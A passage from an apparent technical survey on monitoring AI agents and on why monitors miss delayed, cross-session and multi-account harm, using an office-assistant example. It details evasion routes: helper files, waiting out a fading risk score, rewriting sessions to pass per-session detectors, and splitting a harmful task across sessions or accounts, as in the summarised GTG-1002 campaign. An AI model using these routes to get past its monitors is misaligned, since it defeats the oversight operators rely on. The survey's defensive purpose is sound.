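AgentSight follows only programs that the agent has started, directly or through other programs. The backup program runs on its own schedule, so AgentSight would not follow it. *AgentLoupe* (Bao, Liu and colleagues, 2026) addresses this case by having the kernel attach an identifier to each exchange with the language model. The identifier passes to programs the agent starts and files it writes, and any program that later opens one of those files receives the identifier too. In one test, a compromised agent left a task with the computer's scheduler, and an hour later the task ran and opened a connection to an attacker. AgentLoupe traced the connection back to the original request. It slowed the three test jobs by 4.5% to 8.0%.

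Among published work, this is the closest match to the office example. If the backup program ran on the same machine as the assistant, the recorder could connect the program's reading of the report and the later transfer to the assistant's session. If the backup ran on a separate file server, a recorder on the assistant's machine would record nothing after the write. The evidence is also limited to two case studies, and Bao and colleagues have not measured how often the identifiers create false links or lose real ones. A busy shared folder could spread the identifiers to many programs.

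A monitor can also use kernel records to block actions. In *ActPlane*, Zheng, Wu and colleagues (2026) took 38 rules from real software projects, such as "run the tests before committing a change", and had an agent break each one in three ways: by a direct tool call, through a script, and through a helper file that looked harmless. Three tool-call monitors each detected between 34% and 40% of the 114 violations and handled almost none of the helper-file violations correctly. ActPlane, which works in the kernel, detected 77%. Most of its misses came from rules translated too narrowly into kernel terms. After one revision, it caught 26 of the 28 violations that had gone uncorrected, although the revision drew on those same cases.

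The second ActPlane experiment used 361 workplace and personal-assistance tasks. Without protection, 106 ended in unsafe behaviour, and ActPlane stopped 78 of these. In the remaining 28, the harm was in a chat message, the content of a file, or a service such as a database, none of which the recorder monitored. ActPlane also intervened in 16% of the tasks that had been safe without it.

These misses reflect a general limit. *Autonomous Action Runtime Management (AARM)* (2026), a specification for securing agents' actions, points out that kernel events show a program connecting, writing or opening something, but not whether it is sending an email or querying a database, or what the user asked for. ActPlane surveyed instruction files from 64 software projects and found 1,361 rules for agents. It judged that 607 (45%) could be enforced from events such as starting a program or opening a file.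 Most of the others required reading what a file contained.

The link back to the agent is also often a guess. *ExecWeave* (2026) uses timing and similar names to match tool calls to the programs they start, and it marks each match as inferred, not causal. Recording everything would not remove the guesswork, and *A Study of Kernel Telemetry Options for Security-Oriented Provenance* (2026) found that monitoring a large set of frequently used system calls produces very large logs and loses a considerable share of the entries.

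Wu and colleagues, who built the 102 pairs of tasks, partly address this by having a language model judge the kernel record against the user's request. Their system, Caper, first runs each command in an isolated container with no network access and keeps a snapshot of the state before the command ran. It condenses the recorded effects into a short report, which the model compares with the task. If the model approves, Caper keeps the changes. Otherwise it restores the snapshot and gives the agent a reason. On the paired tasks, Caper blocked the harmful command in 84.3% of the dangerous versions and blocked 1.0% of the harmless ones. A typical decision took about three seconds.

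Two comparisons in the same paper indicate that observing a command's effects and the timing of the check both mattered. When the approver had to predict the effects from the files involved, it prevented slightly more harm but still blocked 61.8% of the twins. Observing the effects allowed it to approve harmless commands with confidence. Another system, YoloFS, showed the agent a summary of the changes after each command and left the agent to undo them. Harm remained in 35.3% of the dangerous tasks, compared with 7.8% with Caper. On a second benchmark, YoloFS ended up with slightly more harm than no protection at all, because the agent could not recall a password once it had been sent. *EPISTEME* (2026) has the same timing problem. It compares the files before and after a command that the agent has declared read-only, so it can prove from the command's effects that the declaration was false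 only after the command has run.

A trial run works only if the effects stay inside the container. Caper can undo a deleted file but not a change to a remote service, so it cuts off network access. It also observes only one run, and a program may behave differently the next time or wait until the trial is over to act. Wu and colleagues did not test Caper against attackers who adapt to it.

In the office example, even a flawless trial run of the assistant's work would show only a new report in the reports folder. The trial would not include the backup program, because the assistant never starts it. The judge could detect the customer rows in the report, but it would have no reason to flag them without information about where the backup program copies the folder each night.

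## Delay between the check, the action and the harm

The nightly backup leaked records that were already in the report when the assistant saved it. In other cases nothing is wrong at the time of the tool call, and the harm depends on what happens later. Suppose that on Monday afternoon a marketing manager asks the office assistant to send the brochures folder to an outside mailing list the next morning. The folder contains only brochures, and the assistant schedules the mailing with the mail server, which will attach whatever is in the folder when it sends. That evening a colleague, unaware of the mailing, saves the renewals list in the folder, so the server will send that list to outsiders in the morning.

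| Time | Event | In the session's log? | Can the monitor stop it? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Monday 16:00 | The assistant schedules the mailing | Yes | Yes |
| Monday 16:05 | The session ends and its log closes | Last entry | No |
| Monday 21:00 | A colleague adds the renewals list | No | No |
| Tuesday 8:00 | The mail server sends the folder | No | No |
| Tuesday 9:00 | The file server reports the overnight changes to the monitor | No | No |

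This story contains three gaps in time. The folder changed after the monitor's check and before the action took effect, which security researchers call a time-of-check to time-of-use fault. The harm occurred after the log had closed. Information about the renewals list reached the monitor an hour after the mailing went out. Each gap can occur without the others. For example, a web page can change while the log is still open, and a command scheduled to delete files on Friday can do harm after the log closes even if nothing changes in the meantime.

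The altered month-end script was already harmful when the monitor allowed it, and opening the script would have shown that. At 16:00 on Monday, there is no such evidence to find. The harmful and harmless histories are the same until 21:00, except perhaps for what the colleague was already planning, so even a log of the entire world state would not have helped the monitor decide.

### When the world changes after the check

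Lilienthal and Hong (2025), in *Mind the Gap*, judged that 56 of 66 ordinary agent tasks leave room for such a change. They started with 97 tasks from AgentDojo, a benchmark in which agents do banking, travel and office work. They dropped tasks about planted instructions and tasks with only one tool call, since a check and a later use require at least two. For the remaining 66, they used the user's request and the benchmark's reference sequence of calls to decide whether the task was vulnerable. A task counted as vulnerable if one call read something that an outside change could alter, such as a calendar, and a later call relied on it staying the same.

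The label means only that a harmful change was possible, and nobody changed anything when labelling the tasks. The reference sequences are correct solutions, yet a monitor that blocked every sequence of this kind would block 85% of them.

Lilienthal and Hong built a sequence-level check. GPT-4o read the tools' descriptions and marked pairs of calls that could form a check followed by a use. The monitor then halted the agent before it completed a marked pair. It caught 25% of the vulnerable reference sequences and 14% of the vulnerable plans that their agent produced. They blame the low rates on the tool descriptions, which don't show what the user wanted. But even a perfect version would recognise only that a change between the two calls could matter, because the calls don't show whether anything changed.

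Lilienthal and Hong also tried rewriting the user's request to discourage vulnerable plans, which reduced the number of such plans from 55 to 53. Fusing the two calls into a single tool worked better, because the agent no longer reasoned between them. In the Slack tasks, this cut the average time between check and use from 1.70 seconds to 0.07. With all three defences in place, the share of executed runs containing a vulnerability fell from 12% to 8%, or by about three runs if every task ran once. They don't explain why only 12% of runs counted as vulnerable before the defences, when they had labelled 55 of the 66 plans vulnerable by hand. The shorter gap is the more convincing result, but fusing calls doesn't help when the user wants a delay, as with a mailing due to go out the next day.

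Rashidi (2026), in *The Balkanization of Execution-Security Research for AI Coding Agents*, surveyed 39 papers and found only one other study of these faults. It attributes them to authorisation that is "checked once and trusted forever". The survey also describes a similar flaw in Claude Code, now patched, that let a project's code run before the user had agreed to trust the project.

The other study, *Atomicity for Agents* (Jiang, Liu and colleagues, 2026), is about agents that operate a web browser. A model often takes several seconds to plan a click, and the page can change in that time. The researchers tested ten open-source agents on nine pages they had built and five real websites. In one case, the user wanted a ticket only if it cost at most $600. The page showed $500 while the agent was planning and $700 by the time it clicked, and all ten agents bought the ticket. A monitor reading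 only the agent's observations and clicks would see a price of $500 and a purchase that appeared to be within budget.

Three of the agents resisted pop-ups and shifting layouts because they selected items by their identity on the page instead of their position on the screen. But all ten failed every case in which a value changed or a time limit expired.

### Events a monitor can stop and events it can only observe

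Knowing about a change is useful only if the monitor can still prevent the harm. *Enforceable Security Policies Revisited* (Basin, Jugé and colleagues, 2012) works out when it can. Schneider's monitor could halt a program before any action. Basin and colleagues distinguish actions that a monitor can stop from those it can only observe, such as the tick of a clock. If an action that the monitor can only observe breaks the policy, the monitor detects the violation but cannot prevent it.

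The paper illustrates this with two policies and five kinds of event: tick, fail, login, request and deliver. A tick marks the passing of one time unit. The monitor can stop logins, requests and deliveries, but it can only observe ticks and failures.

One policy forbids logins within three time units of a failure. The monitor can enforce it with a counter:

1. When a failure occurs, the monitor sets the counter to 0. It can't stop the failure, but a failure alone doesn't break the policy.
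2. Each tick adds 1.
3. If a login arrives while the counter is at 3 or less, the monitor stops it. (If the failure came just before a tick, three ticks cover little more than two time units, so the login has to wait for a fourth.)
4. After the fourth tick, the monitor allows logins again.

Only a login can break this policy, and the monitor can stop every login.

The other policy says that a delivery must follow every request within three time units, unless the system stops first. Here the monitor runs into trouble:

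1. A request arrives. The monitor must allow it, because the system may well deliver in time.
2. Three ticks pass without a delivery. The run still complies, because the delivery could come before the next tick, so a transparent monitor must let it continue.
3. The fourth tick arrives. This breaks the policy, and the monitor cannot stop a tick.

Halting the system after the third tick would prevent the violation, but it would also halt runs in which the delivery was about to arrive. Refusing the request at the start has the same drawback.

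Both policies are safety properties, yet the monitor can enforce only one of them, so Schneider's condition is necessary but not sufficient. Basin and colleagues prove a stricter one. Let $P$ be the set of histories that comply with the policy and $O$ the set of events that the monitor can only observe. Then for every history $\sigma$,

$$\sigma \notin P \;\Rightarrow\; \exists i:\ \sigma_i \notin O \text{ and no continuation of } \sigma_1 \ldots \sigma_i \text{ is in } P$$

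In words, the event that first puts a violation beyond repair must always be one that the monitor can stop. A request followed by four ticks fails this test. (The theorem also requires that the empty history complies and that a computer can decide whether a finite history could still be part of a compliant one.)

In the office, the leak becomes irreversible when the mailing goes out at 8:00, which the assistant's monitor cannot stop. The monitor could have stopped the scheduling at 16:00, but the mailing would have been harmless if the colleague had saved the list somewhere else. This monitor therefore can't enforce the policy without also blocking harmless mailings, however much it knows. *You May Delay, but Time Will Not* (2025), a mathematical study of delayed control, models the same problem. The controller chooses an action and a delay, and events outside its control can change the situation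 before the action runs.

The result depends on what the monitor can do. Basin and colleagues considered monitors that halt a system, but a monitor that could make the delivery itself could do so after the third tick. Hublet, Lima and colleagues built EnfGuard, a monitor that can issue commands at any time, without waiting for the system to act. Such a monitor, with authority over the mail server, could cancel the mailing at any time before 8:00.

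The monitor would still need information about the renewals list in time. *Runtime Verification of Temporal Properties over Out-of-order Data Streams* (Basin, Klaedtke and Zălinescu, 2017) presents a monitoring method for systems whose messages to the monitor may arrive late or get lost. Such a method can help establish what happened, but by 9:00 on Tuesday there is nothing left to cancel.

### Checking again at the moment of effect

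The natural remedy for an outdated check is to repeat it just before the action. Jiang and colleagues added this to one of their browser agents. The browser records changes to the page while the model plans, and if it has recorded any before the click, the software cancels the click and alerts the user. The fault occurred in all 14 cases without this defence, but with it the fault occurred in none of them over ten runs of each. Telling the agent in its prompt to be careful about page updates made no measurable difference.

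About 0.13 seconds passed between the last check and the click, compared with roughly ten seconds of planning. Jiang and colleagues argue that an attacker would struggle to time a change to fall within such a short gap, because planning time varies. However, harmless changes, such as a refreshed advertisement, also cancel clicks, and the researchers did not measure how often.

In *Stale Does Not Mean Unsafe*, Zheng, Long and colleagues (2026) measured how often checks block safe writes, using sixteen database operations such as deleting a file or granting someone a role. Another program changed the data just before each write. One check rejected a write if the record had changed in any way since the agent's software read it, and this blocked 80% of the writes that were still safe. Another retested the operation's stated safety conditions as part of the write itself, and blocked none of the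 safe writes. Neither check let through an unsafe write when the stated conditions covered the danger.

The researchers also tested five dangers that the stated conditions didn't cover, such as another job starting to use a file that the agent was about to delete. The check of stated conditions let all five through. The cruder check stopped the three in which the record itself had changed.

It matters that the check is part of the write, because a separate check can miss a change that lands between the two. When a change landed in that gap in the test, 45.5% of attempts ended in an unsafe write, the same as with no check. When changes arrived at random times instead, the separate check let through at most 0.2%. Keeping the gap short therefore protects well against accidents, but not against someone who can time a change to fall within it.

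For the office mailing, the check has to run in the mail server at 8:00, long after the assistant's session has ended. It must look for customer records, and nobody may add files between the check and the sending. Zheng and colleagues tested a similar arrangement, in which a deletion and any new use of the file had to wait for the same lock. This eliminated the unsafe deletions and added about 0.2 milliseconds to a typical deletion. In an office, such a lock would make every person and program saving to the folder wait briefly for the mail server, including programs that the monitor doesn't control.

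Jiang and colleagues describe an older operating-systems technique of settling on a specific object early instead of looking up its name again later. If the assistant scheduled a fixed copy of the approved brochures, the mailing would leave out the renewals list, but it would also leave out any correction someone made to a brochure overnight. A fixed copy also can't help if the danger comes from a change elsewhere, such as a recipient ceasing to be a trusted partner before morning.

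### Holding actions before release

A company could also delay irreversible actions so that late warnings can arrive in time. *CoAgent* (2026), a system for agents that work on shared data, delays payments and outside email. Unlike its other tools, these have no script that can undo them, so the software blocks an agent's calls to them until every agent ahead of it in the order has committed its work. The drawback is that agents have to wait for each other.

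Holding an action also gives the world more time to change. The scheduled mailing was in effect a sixteen-hour hold, and the renewals list was added to the folder during those hours. A longer hold wouldn't fix this. If the file server reports changes an hour late, the monitor's record at 8:00 shows what the folder contained at 7:00, and its record at noon shows what was there at 11:00, so the last hour is always missing. Holding works better with a fixed copy, because the company can wait until all reports about that copy have arrived and then send exactly what it checked.

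Some actions can't wait, because the rest of the work depends on the response. In *Runtime Enforcement With Partial Control*, Khoury and Hallé (2018) discuss monitors that let a program continue as if an action had happened and release the action only once it proves safe. They cite earlier researchers' point that a monitor can't pretend to send an email and wait for the reply before deciding whether to send it. A monitor can hold brochures for a day, but a conversation with a customer can't continue until it releases the first message.

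If releases need human approval, they also take people's time. *Can You Undo It?* (Waghmare and Sufi, 2026) sorts 536 agent tools into five classes by how well their effects can be undone. It puts 115 in the least reversible class, which includes any tool meant to deliver content to outsiders, even if the sender can delete the message afterwards. These labels are drafts, and when Sufi reviewed a sample with AI assistance, only 75 of 148 ratings matched them.

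Waghmare and Sufi then replayed recorded agent runs to see when a guard would have asked for approval. Like the office monitor, the guard becomes stricter about calls that can send data out once the session has read data, and it also asks about other actions that are hard to undo. It would have asked 1,904 times over 1,209 harmless runs, and it would have asked before the harmful action in all 29 attack runs where they could identify that action. But an approver who looked at the mailing on Monday afternoon would have found only brochures. The approver would have to review the current contents at the time of release.

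The hold offers no protection after it ends. *When Agents Act Unwatched* (2026) makes the related point that cancelling a tool call doesn't remove data that somebody has already copied.

### Predicting the violation

A monitor that waits until a violation is certain fails under the delivery policy, so a monitor might instead act on the probability of a violation. The monitor in *ProbGuard* (Wang, Wei and colleagues, 2026) does this. It reduces each situation to a few yes-or-no facts, such as whether the stove is on and whether the household robot is in the kitchen. It learns from recorded runs how often one combination of facts leads to another, then calculates the probability that the current run will stay safe. If this falls below a threshold, it intervenes. For rules with a deadline, it adds a countdown to the facts.

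This is consistent with Basin and colleagues, because ProbGuard gives up transparency. It intervenes while the run might still turn out well, and the threshold determines how often.

In a driving simulator, ProbGuard warned of every violation in seven test scenarios. At a threshold of 0.3, it raised no false alarms on safe runs, and its average warning time ranged from less than a second in three scenarios to 15.84 seconds in another. At a threshold of 0.7, the longest average was 38.66 seconds, but ProbGuard also flagged every safe run. The simulated car did not use a language model.

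Wang, Wei and colleagues also tested household agents run by GPT-4o-mini, a small OpenAI model. Without a monitor, 40.63% of runs were unsafe and the agents completed 59.38% of tasks. When ProbGuard stopped every run whose predicted probability of staying safe fell below 0.9, only 2.60% of runs were unsafe, but the agents completed just 10.42% of tasks. When it instead warned the agent at the same threshold and let it choose another action, 14.07% of runs were unsafe and the agents completed 47.74% of tasks.

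A car about to break a rule usually gives some sign beforehand, such as its speed or its distance from the car ahead. The scheduled mailing gives no such sign at 16:00. ProbGuard could learn that one in 500 overnight mailings from shared folders goes wrong, but it would assign that risk to every mailing with the same recorded facts, so the company would have to stop all of them or none. A monitor whose risk score fades with time would be even less likely to act by morning. ProbGuard's developers acknowledge that the model can miss delayed effects if the chosen facts are too coarse. Adding the folder's contents to the facts and updating them overnight would help, but a monitor with that information could simply check the folder at 8:00.

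## Harm spread over sessions and accounts

On Monday a manager asks the office assistant which customers bring in the most money. The assistant reads the renewals list and saves a note in the drafts folder listing the three largest customers and what each one pays. The monitor's flag is now set, but nobody asks for an outside email before the session ends and the flag clears. On Tuesday a colleague asks the assistant to send the note to an outside consultant. The assistant reads the file and emails it, and the monitor allows both calls because the assistant hasn't accessed the customer folder in Tuesday's session.

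Tuesday's log contains three company names and three sums of money. If somebody had copied them from a public list of government contracts, the log would be the same and the email would be harmless. Monday's log shows where the names came from and which file they went into, so anyone who reads both logs can spot the leak. The monitor could not connect them because it discarded Monday's information overnight.

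### What resets and what persists

In *Safety Does Not Compose*, a paper about agents that run unattended in long loops, Wu and colleagues report that every single-session defence they know of resets the count of past violations, the current permissions and the saved checkpoints to fixed values at the start of each session. They don't consider this a bug, because a monitor that depends only on the current session is easier to analyse. The reset is also useful in the office, where it lets the assistant send outside email again after somebody has used the customer folder.

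Files and people retain information after a session ends. *Cross-Session Threats in AI Agents* (Azarafrooz, 2026) lists places where an attack can build up between sessions: the agent's long-term memory, shared files, database rows, scheduled jobs, and the attacker's own notes. In one example, a secret enters as a configuration value, becomes neutral prose in a weekly digest, and leaves as an attachment to a status update. Nothing at any step marks the text as coming from a protected source. The note about the three largest customers leaves the office in much the same way.

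Dividing a task also makes the model itself less likely to refuse. *Magnet* (Isak and Dressman, 2026) tested nine models on two harmful tasks, each broken into pieces. On average, the attack succeeded 18.7% of the time when all the pieces came in one prompt, 26% when they came one after another in the same conversation, and 37.4% when each piece went to a fresh session. Two models showed no meaningful increase.

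A loop also gives an attacker many attempts. If a defence fails with probability $\varepsilon$ in each round, and the failures are independent, the probability of at least one failure in $N$ rounds is

$$1 - (1 - \varepsilon)^N$$

With $\varepsilon = 0.05$, this probability first passes one half at the fourteenth round, at 51%. So a defence that works 95% of the time on one task will probably fail at least once in a loop of 14 rounds.

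Wu and colleagues point out that the independence assumption is wrong for a monitor with fixed rules, which blocks the same attack on every retry. Their measurements don't follow the formula either. Against one set of attacks, a session-bound defence failed in 2.9% of five-round loops, 6.2% of ten-round loops and 6.2% of twenty-round loops. If failures were independent, the five-round rate would imply about 11% at twenty rounds.

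### Suspicion that fades

A company could have the monitor carry a risk score from one session to the next and lower it over time, on the theory that an old read matters less than a recent one. This would be a compromise between erasing all history overnight and keeping it forever.

Suppose reading the renewals list sets the score to 0.9, the score halves each round, and the monitor blocks outside email while the score is at least 0.2. The score falls to 0.45 after one round, 0.225 after two, and 0.1125 after three. The monitor then allows outside email again, even though the note in the drafts folder hasn't changed.

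Wu and colleagues prove this in general. If the score starts at $\rho$, each round multiplies it by $\gamma$ (a number between 0 and 1), the monitor blocks while it is at least $\theta$, and no new evidence arrives, the block ends after

$$k^* = \left\lfloor \frac{\log(\rho/\theta)}{\log(1/\gamma)} \right\rfloor + 1$$

rounds. The brackets mean rounding down. The length of the loop doesn't appear in the formula, so an attacker waits three rounds in the example whether the loop runs for ten rounds or ten thousand. A slower fade lengthens the wait but never makes it depend on how long the agent will keep running.

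With a score of 0.8, a multiplier of 0.7 and a threshold of 0.5, the formula predicts a wait of two rounds. In tests with these values, the fading score stopped every attack after a wait of one round, but 97.0% succeeded after a wait of two, about the same as with no carried-over score. A score that did not fade stopped all attacks at every wait tested, up to four rounds.

### LoopHarness keeps its state for the whole loop

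LoopHarness, the defence that Wu and colleagues built, runs outside whatever monitor works within each session. In each round the agent looks for new tasks, carries them out in one or more sessions, checks the results and saves what it has learned. LoopHarness keeps five kinds of state across all these rounds:

- A record of rejected tasks and of permissions. A task that LoopHarness has rejected can't come back without an approval issued after the rejection, and nobody can combine two approvals to cover an action that neither covers alone.
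- A risk score, $\Xi$, which stops fading once certain rules have been broken.
- A tamper-evident copy of the agent's memory. An entry can lose trust automatically, but it needs a signed authorisation to gain any, and LoopHarness returns only trusted entries to the agent.
- A history of mismatches between what the agent claimed to have done and what its tools did. An arbiter uses it, along with fixed rules and at most one call per round to a different model, to decide whether to accept the round.
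- Counters for risky irreversible actions and for expensive checks. When a counter reaches its limit, the loop stops and LoopHarness alerts the operator.

The risk score follows a simple update:

$$\Xi_i = \max(r_i,\ \gamma_i\,\Xi_{i-1})$$

Here $\Xi_i$ is the score after round $i$, and $r_i$ is the largest piece of attack evidence found in that round. The multiplier $\gamma_i$ starts below 1 and permanently becomes 1 when a rule-based check finds a violation such as a forged source or an altered memory. The importance of an action doesn't count towards $r_i$, because an authorised deletion can be drastic without being a sign of attack. The arbiter's uncertainty doesn't count either.

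#### What extra memory can't fix

Keeping more state helps only if the state contains something that separates harm from normal work. Let $V_i$ be everything the session monitor reads in round $i$, including any memory the agent recalls. Suppose that an attacker spreads a harmful task over several rounds and that

$$\mathcal{L}_a(V_1, \ldots, V_N) = \mathcal{L}_b(V_1, \ldots, V_N)$$

where $\mathcal{L}_a$ is the probability distribution of these inputs in attacked loops and $\mathcal{L}_b$ their distribution in harmless ones. As with the altered script, the monitor's detection rate must then equal its false-alarm rate, this time over the whole series of sessions.

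Wu and colleagues say that resetting a monitor does not by itself create this condition, and that saving the same logs for longer does not end it. The two office sessions don't meet the condition, since Monday's and Tuesday's logs together show the leak. They could meet it if a colleague reworded the note overnight and saved it under a new name. The logs might then match those of a history in which the colleague typed up public figures instead, and even a monitor that remembered every session perfectly could not tell which history had happened.

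#### The bound on irreversible actions

LoopHarness does not promise to prevent every unauthorised action. It limits how many the operator should expect, however long the loop runs:

$$\mathbb{E}[U_{1:N}] \le B + m - 1 + \frac{m}{\delta_M}$$

$U_{1:N}$ is the number of unauthorised irreversible actions, such as payments or outside emails, that the agent completes in $N$ rounds, and $\mathbb{E}$ denotes the average. LoopHarness stops the loop when the number of risky irreversible actions reaches $B$. $m$ is the maximum number of irreversible actions in one round. $\delta_M$ is the lowest probability, across all rounds and histories, that the arbiter detects an unauthorised action that the fixed rules have accepted.

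The first part of the bound, $B + m - 1$, covers actions that break a fixed rule. Each one adds to a counter that never goes down. The counter is at most $B - 1$ at the last check before the loop stops, and at most $m$ more actions can occur before the next check. This part doesn't depend on any model's judgment, so it holds even if the arbiter's model helps the attacker.

The rest of the bound covers actions that satisfy every written rule but the operator would not have wanted. Each round that contains such an action ends the loop with probability at least $\delta_M$, so on average there are at most $1/\delta_M$ such rounds, with at most $m$ actions in each. If $B = 5$, $m = 2$ and $\delta_M = 0.5$, the whole bound is $5 + 2 - 1 + 4 = 10$.

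A limit of ten is useful for an agent that issues small refunds for a year, but much less useful for a company with one customer list, because the first email can contain the whole list. The proof also assumes that a single gate counts every irreversible action. The nightly backup and the scheduled mailing send data without passing through any gate in the assistant's software, so the bound does not cover them.

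Nobody has measured $\delta_M$. Wu and colleagues tried 18 variants of an attack designed with full knowledge of LoopHarness, and LoopHarness countered at least 51% of the attempts in the worst variant. No attack in that test achieved its final goal. But most of the attempts were not the rule-abiding attacks that $\delta_M$ describes, so the 51% is only suggestive.

#### Test results

The main test used 200 tasks from Agent-SafetyBench, a collection of simulated environments for agents. Each task was the target of five families of attack, giving 1,000 attacked loops of ten rounds each. The final action always looked ordinary. In four families, the violation was visible only across records from several rounds, such as an approval that was older than the task's rejection. In the fifth, the evidence was a mismatch between the promised outcome and what the tools had done.

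Attacks succeeded in 0.1% of loops with LoopHarness and in 88.4% to 97.6% with the five baselines. LoopHarness completed 96.9% of the matching harmless tasks. Four of the baselines, including a session-bound defence and one with a fading score, let 97.6% of attacks succeed and completed about 97% of harmless tasks, so in effect they did not check for these violations.

This result is less surprising than it looks, because Wu and colleagues wrote each family of attacks to break a rule that a particular part of LoopHarness enforces, and the baselines had no such rules. Removing a part raised the success rate of the attacks written against it by 96 to 97.5 percentage points. The test therefore shows that the rules work and that each part is needed, but not how LoopHarness would do against attacks its designers hadn't thought of.

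The permanent risk score has a drawback that the headline figures don't show. When an attacker tried only to trigger the block, none of the loops finished all their work, compared with 100% of unattacked loops. LoopHarness had no procedure for lifting the block. Wu and colleagues recommend adding one that requires a verified person and applies only to a specific task. In the office, a flag that never cleared itself would block outside email the first time anybody opened the renewals list, and somebody would soon be clearing it every morning without checking.

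LoopHarness would probably also miss the office leak. An authorised person reading an authorised folder triggers none of its permanent flags. Its memory guard tracks whether untrusted text has gained authority, not whether confidential text is about to leave the office.

### Following the data instead of the session

Labeling the note would be more useful than flagging the assistant. If the note were marked "from the customer folder", the monitor could block that one email on Tuesday and allow the others.

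Shah and Kathrotia (2026), in *Securing and Auditing Long-Horizon LLM Agents*, propose keeping such labels in the software that runs the agent. This software moves information between the model's current context, the session's history, the agent's long-term memory and the outside world. It would record each transfer, with one label for how far to trust the content and another for how sensitive it is. Each record would also contain a fingerprint of the previous one, which makes later tampering detectable, and the agent couldn't write to the storage that holds the records.

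Replacing the older parts of an overlong conversation with a summary is one of the riskier steps, because the summary can leave things out. In one set of tests that Shah and Kathrotia cite, summaries kept on average only 17% of the constraints a user had set. A manager's remark that the figures are for internal use could disappear this way. Shah and Kathrotia's record lists which constraints and identifiers survived each summary and links to the full original. When the software merges entries in long-term memory, the record lists the sources, their authority, and any older entries that the new one replaces.

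Restoring a session to an earlier state causes a different problem. Suppose the assistant reads the renewals list, then somebody cancels the task and the software restores the session to the point before the read. The session's history no longer contains the customer rows, but the server that runs the model may still hold its processed version of them. Shah and Kathrotia cite a study in which such leftovers changed a protected decision in 25 of 63 cases, although the deleted text was absent from the new request. Shah and Kathrotia's record links the restored files, history and memory to the server's stored state, so that a mismatch shows up. It also notes which actions had already taken effect, because restoring the session doesn't undo actions such as sending an email.

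They tested this on 240 controlled runs, half of which contained a deliberately introduced fault. The full records exposed 98.3% of the faults, while a log of tool calls alone exposed 16.7%. Neither produced a false alarm. Checks that needed no language model found 91.7%, missing only the faults where a constraint was lost in a summary's paraphrase. Each record took up about half a kilobyte and typically took less than a tenth of a millisecond to write.

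The gap between 98.3% and 16.7% is convincing evidence that tool-call logs omit a lot. It is weaker evidence that the new records would catch most faults in practice, because Shah and Kathrotia chose both the faults and the record fields and have not yet tested the method on live systems.

For the note in the drafts folder, the method works as long as the software can match the file it reads on Tuesday to the one it wrote on Monday. If the colleague copies the text into a new document by hand, the new document won't have the label. Labels can also spread too widely. Shah and Kathrotia warn that if a summary takes the lowest trust level of anything in it, a single untrusted web page marks the whole summary as untrusted. They suggest summarising trusted and untrusted material separately.

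### Recognising one attack among many sessions

Some attackers divide their work deliberately. Anthropic's *Disrupting the first reported AI-orchestrated cyber espionage campaign* (2025) describes a group that the company calls GTG-1002 and identifies as Chinese and state-sponsored. The group used Claude Code against about 30 organisations and broke into a handful of them. Its software split each operation into technical tasks that looked legitimate on their own, and the operators claimed to be doing defensive security testing. The software tracked progress outside the model and combined results from many sessions. Anthropic estimates that the AI did 80% to 90% of the tactical work.

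The activity was eventually detected because it was sustained, which is some evidence for looking across sessions. Anthropic doesn't say how much damage had happened by then or how many similar campaigns it missed. *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (2026) reports that every class of attacker Anthropic investigated has since adopted this way of working.

A provider that keeps all the sessions still has to recognise which ones belong together. Azarafrooz built a benchmark, CSTM-Bench, to measure how well language models do this. It has two versions, each with 54 scenarios that together contain about 1,100 sessions. In each version, 26 scenarios contain an attack on an agent, 14 contain ordinary work, and 14 contain harmless work that resembles an attack, such as a long run of routine approvals followed by one more request. Each scenario includes a written policy for the agent that defines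 what counts as a violation.

In the first version, at least one session in every attack looks suspicious by itself. Azarafrooz made the second version by having one model rewrite the suspicious sessions until another model, judging each session alone, no longer flagged them. The rewriting model had to keep the web addresses, file names and other details that connect the sessions. After the rewriting, no single session looked suspicious in 12 of the 26 attacks.

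He then compared three detectors, all using Claude Sonnet 4.6. The first judged each session separately. The second received every message from every session in order. The third received only the 50 items that a ranking program had selected as the most surprising so far.

| Detector | Attacks caught, first version | Attacks caught, second version | False alarms, ordinary work | False alarms, work resembling an attack |
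|---|---|---|---|---|
| One session at a time | 26 of 26 | 14 of 26 | 3 of 14 | 9 of 14 |
| Every message | 23 of 26 | 13 of 26 | 0 of 14 | 7 of 14 |
| 50-item memory | 25 of 26 | 19 of 26 | 0 of 14 | 3 of 14 |

The single-session detector was bound to do worse, because the rewriting targeted it. But the detector that saw every message also dropped by almost half, even though it had all the connecting details and the longest log filled less than 15% of the text the model can take in. It found 5 of the 12 attacks that no single session revealed, but missed 6 that the single-session detector still caught, apparently because a few bad sessions looked like noise among many sessions presented as authorised work.

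The detectors differ more sharply when their false-alarm rates are subtracted from their detection rates. In the second version, the difference was 11 percentage points for the single-session detector, 25 for the one with every message, and 62 for the one with the 50-item memory. The small memory held up best, although it too lost six attacks. Its model received a different prompt written for that kind of input, which may have helped.

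With 26 attacks per version, the margins of error overlap, and Azarafrooz asks readers to treat the results as directional. The scenarios are synthetic, and he used one family of models for every role, including the attacker's. He is the only author and works at a security firm. I trust the ranking of the three detectors less than the finding that more text doesn't guarantee better detection, which the first version also shows.

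Isak and Dressman are sceptical of detectors that keep only a small memory of past sessions. In their tests, a detector that compressed past sessions got worse at separating attacks from normal use both when harmless sessions diluted the evidence and when an attacker filled the history with duplicates. They argue that nobody can know in advance which innocent-looking piece will matter later. Their own detector, Magnet, therefore starts from an expert-written list of the components each type of attack needs. It adds the components a user obtains in each session to a permanent inventory for that user. The inventory counts each component once and keeps it however many harmless sessions follow. Magnet flags the user when the inventory covers a set share of any attack's components.

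This avoids the fading problem, but an honest user's inventory never shrinks either. A web developer who builds login pages and writes email software for years will collect some of the same components as a fraudster, so the threshold has to be high enough to allow for that. Magnet also can't detect an attack that isn't on the list. *Benchmarking Misuse Mitigation Against Covert Adversaries* (2025) found that a monitor that looked for clusters of harmful requests across a user's conversations reduced misuse, but that divided tasks could still often get past it.

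### One person with several accounts

All of these detectors need to know whose sessions to combine. Suppose the company decides that nobody needs more than ten customer records a day, and the monitor counts the records that each account reads. One employee has a personal account, knows the passwords for the reception desk and training room accounts, and still has an account from an old job. The employee reads ten records through each account, collects all 40 in a day, and takes them home. Four employees who each looked up ten customers would have left the same four logs.

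Better memory doesn't help a monitor detect harm spread over several accounts, because the log doesn't show who was using each one. Isak and Dressman acknowledge this limit in Magnet, which keeps its inventory by user ID. They assume that an attacker doesn't spread the work over several IDs.

*Decomposition Attacks Across Unlinkable Identities* (Sun, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) distinguishes the requests that a service can link, through accounts, timing and similar signs, from the requests whose answers reach the same person. A limit per account treats these two groups as the same. If the service's groups are too small, an attack is split into pieces that each look harmless, and if they are too large, the requests of unrelated people together look like an attack.

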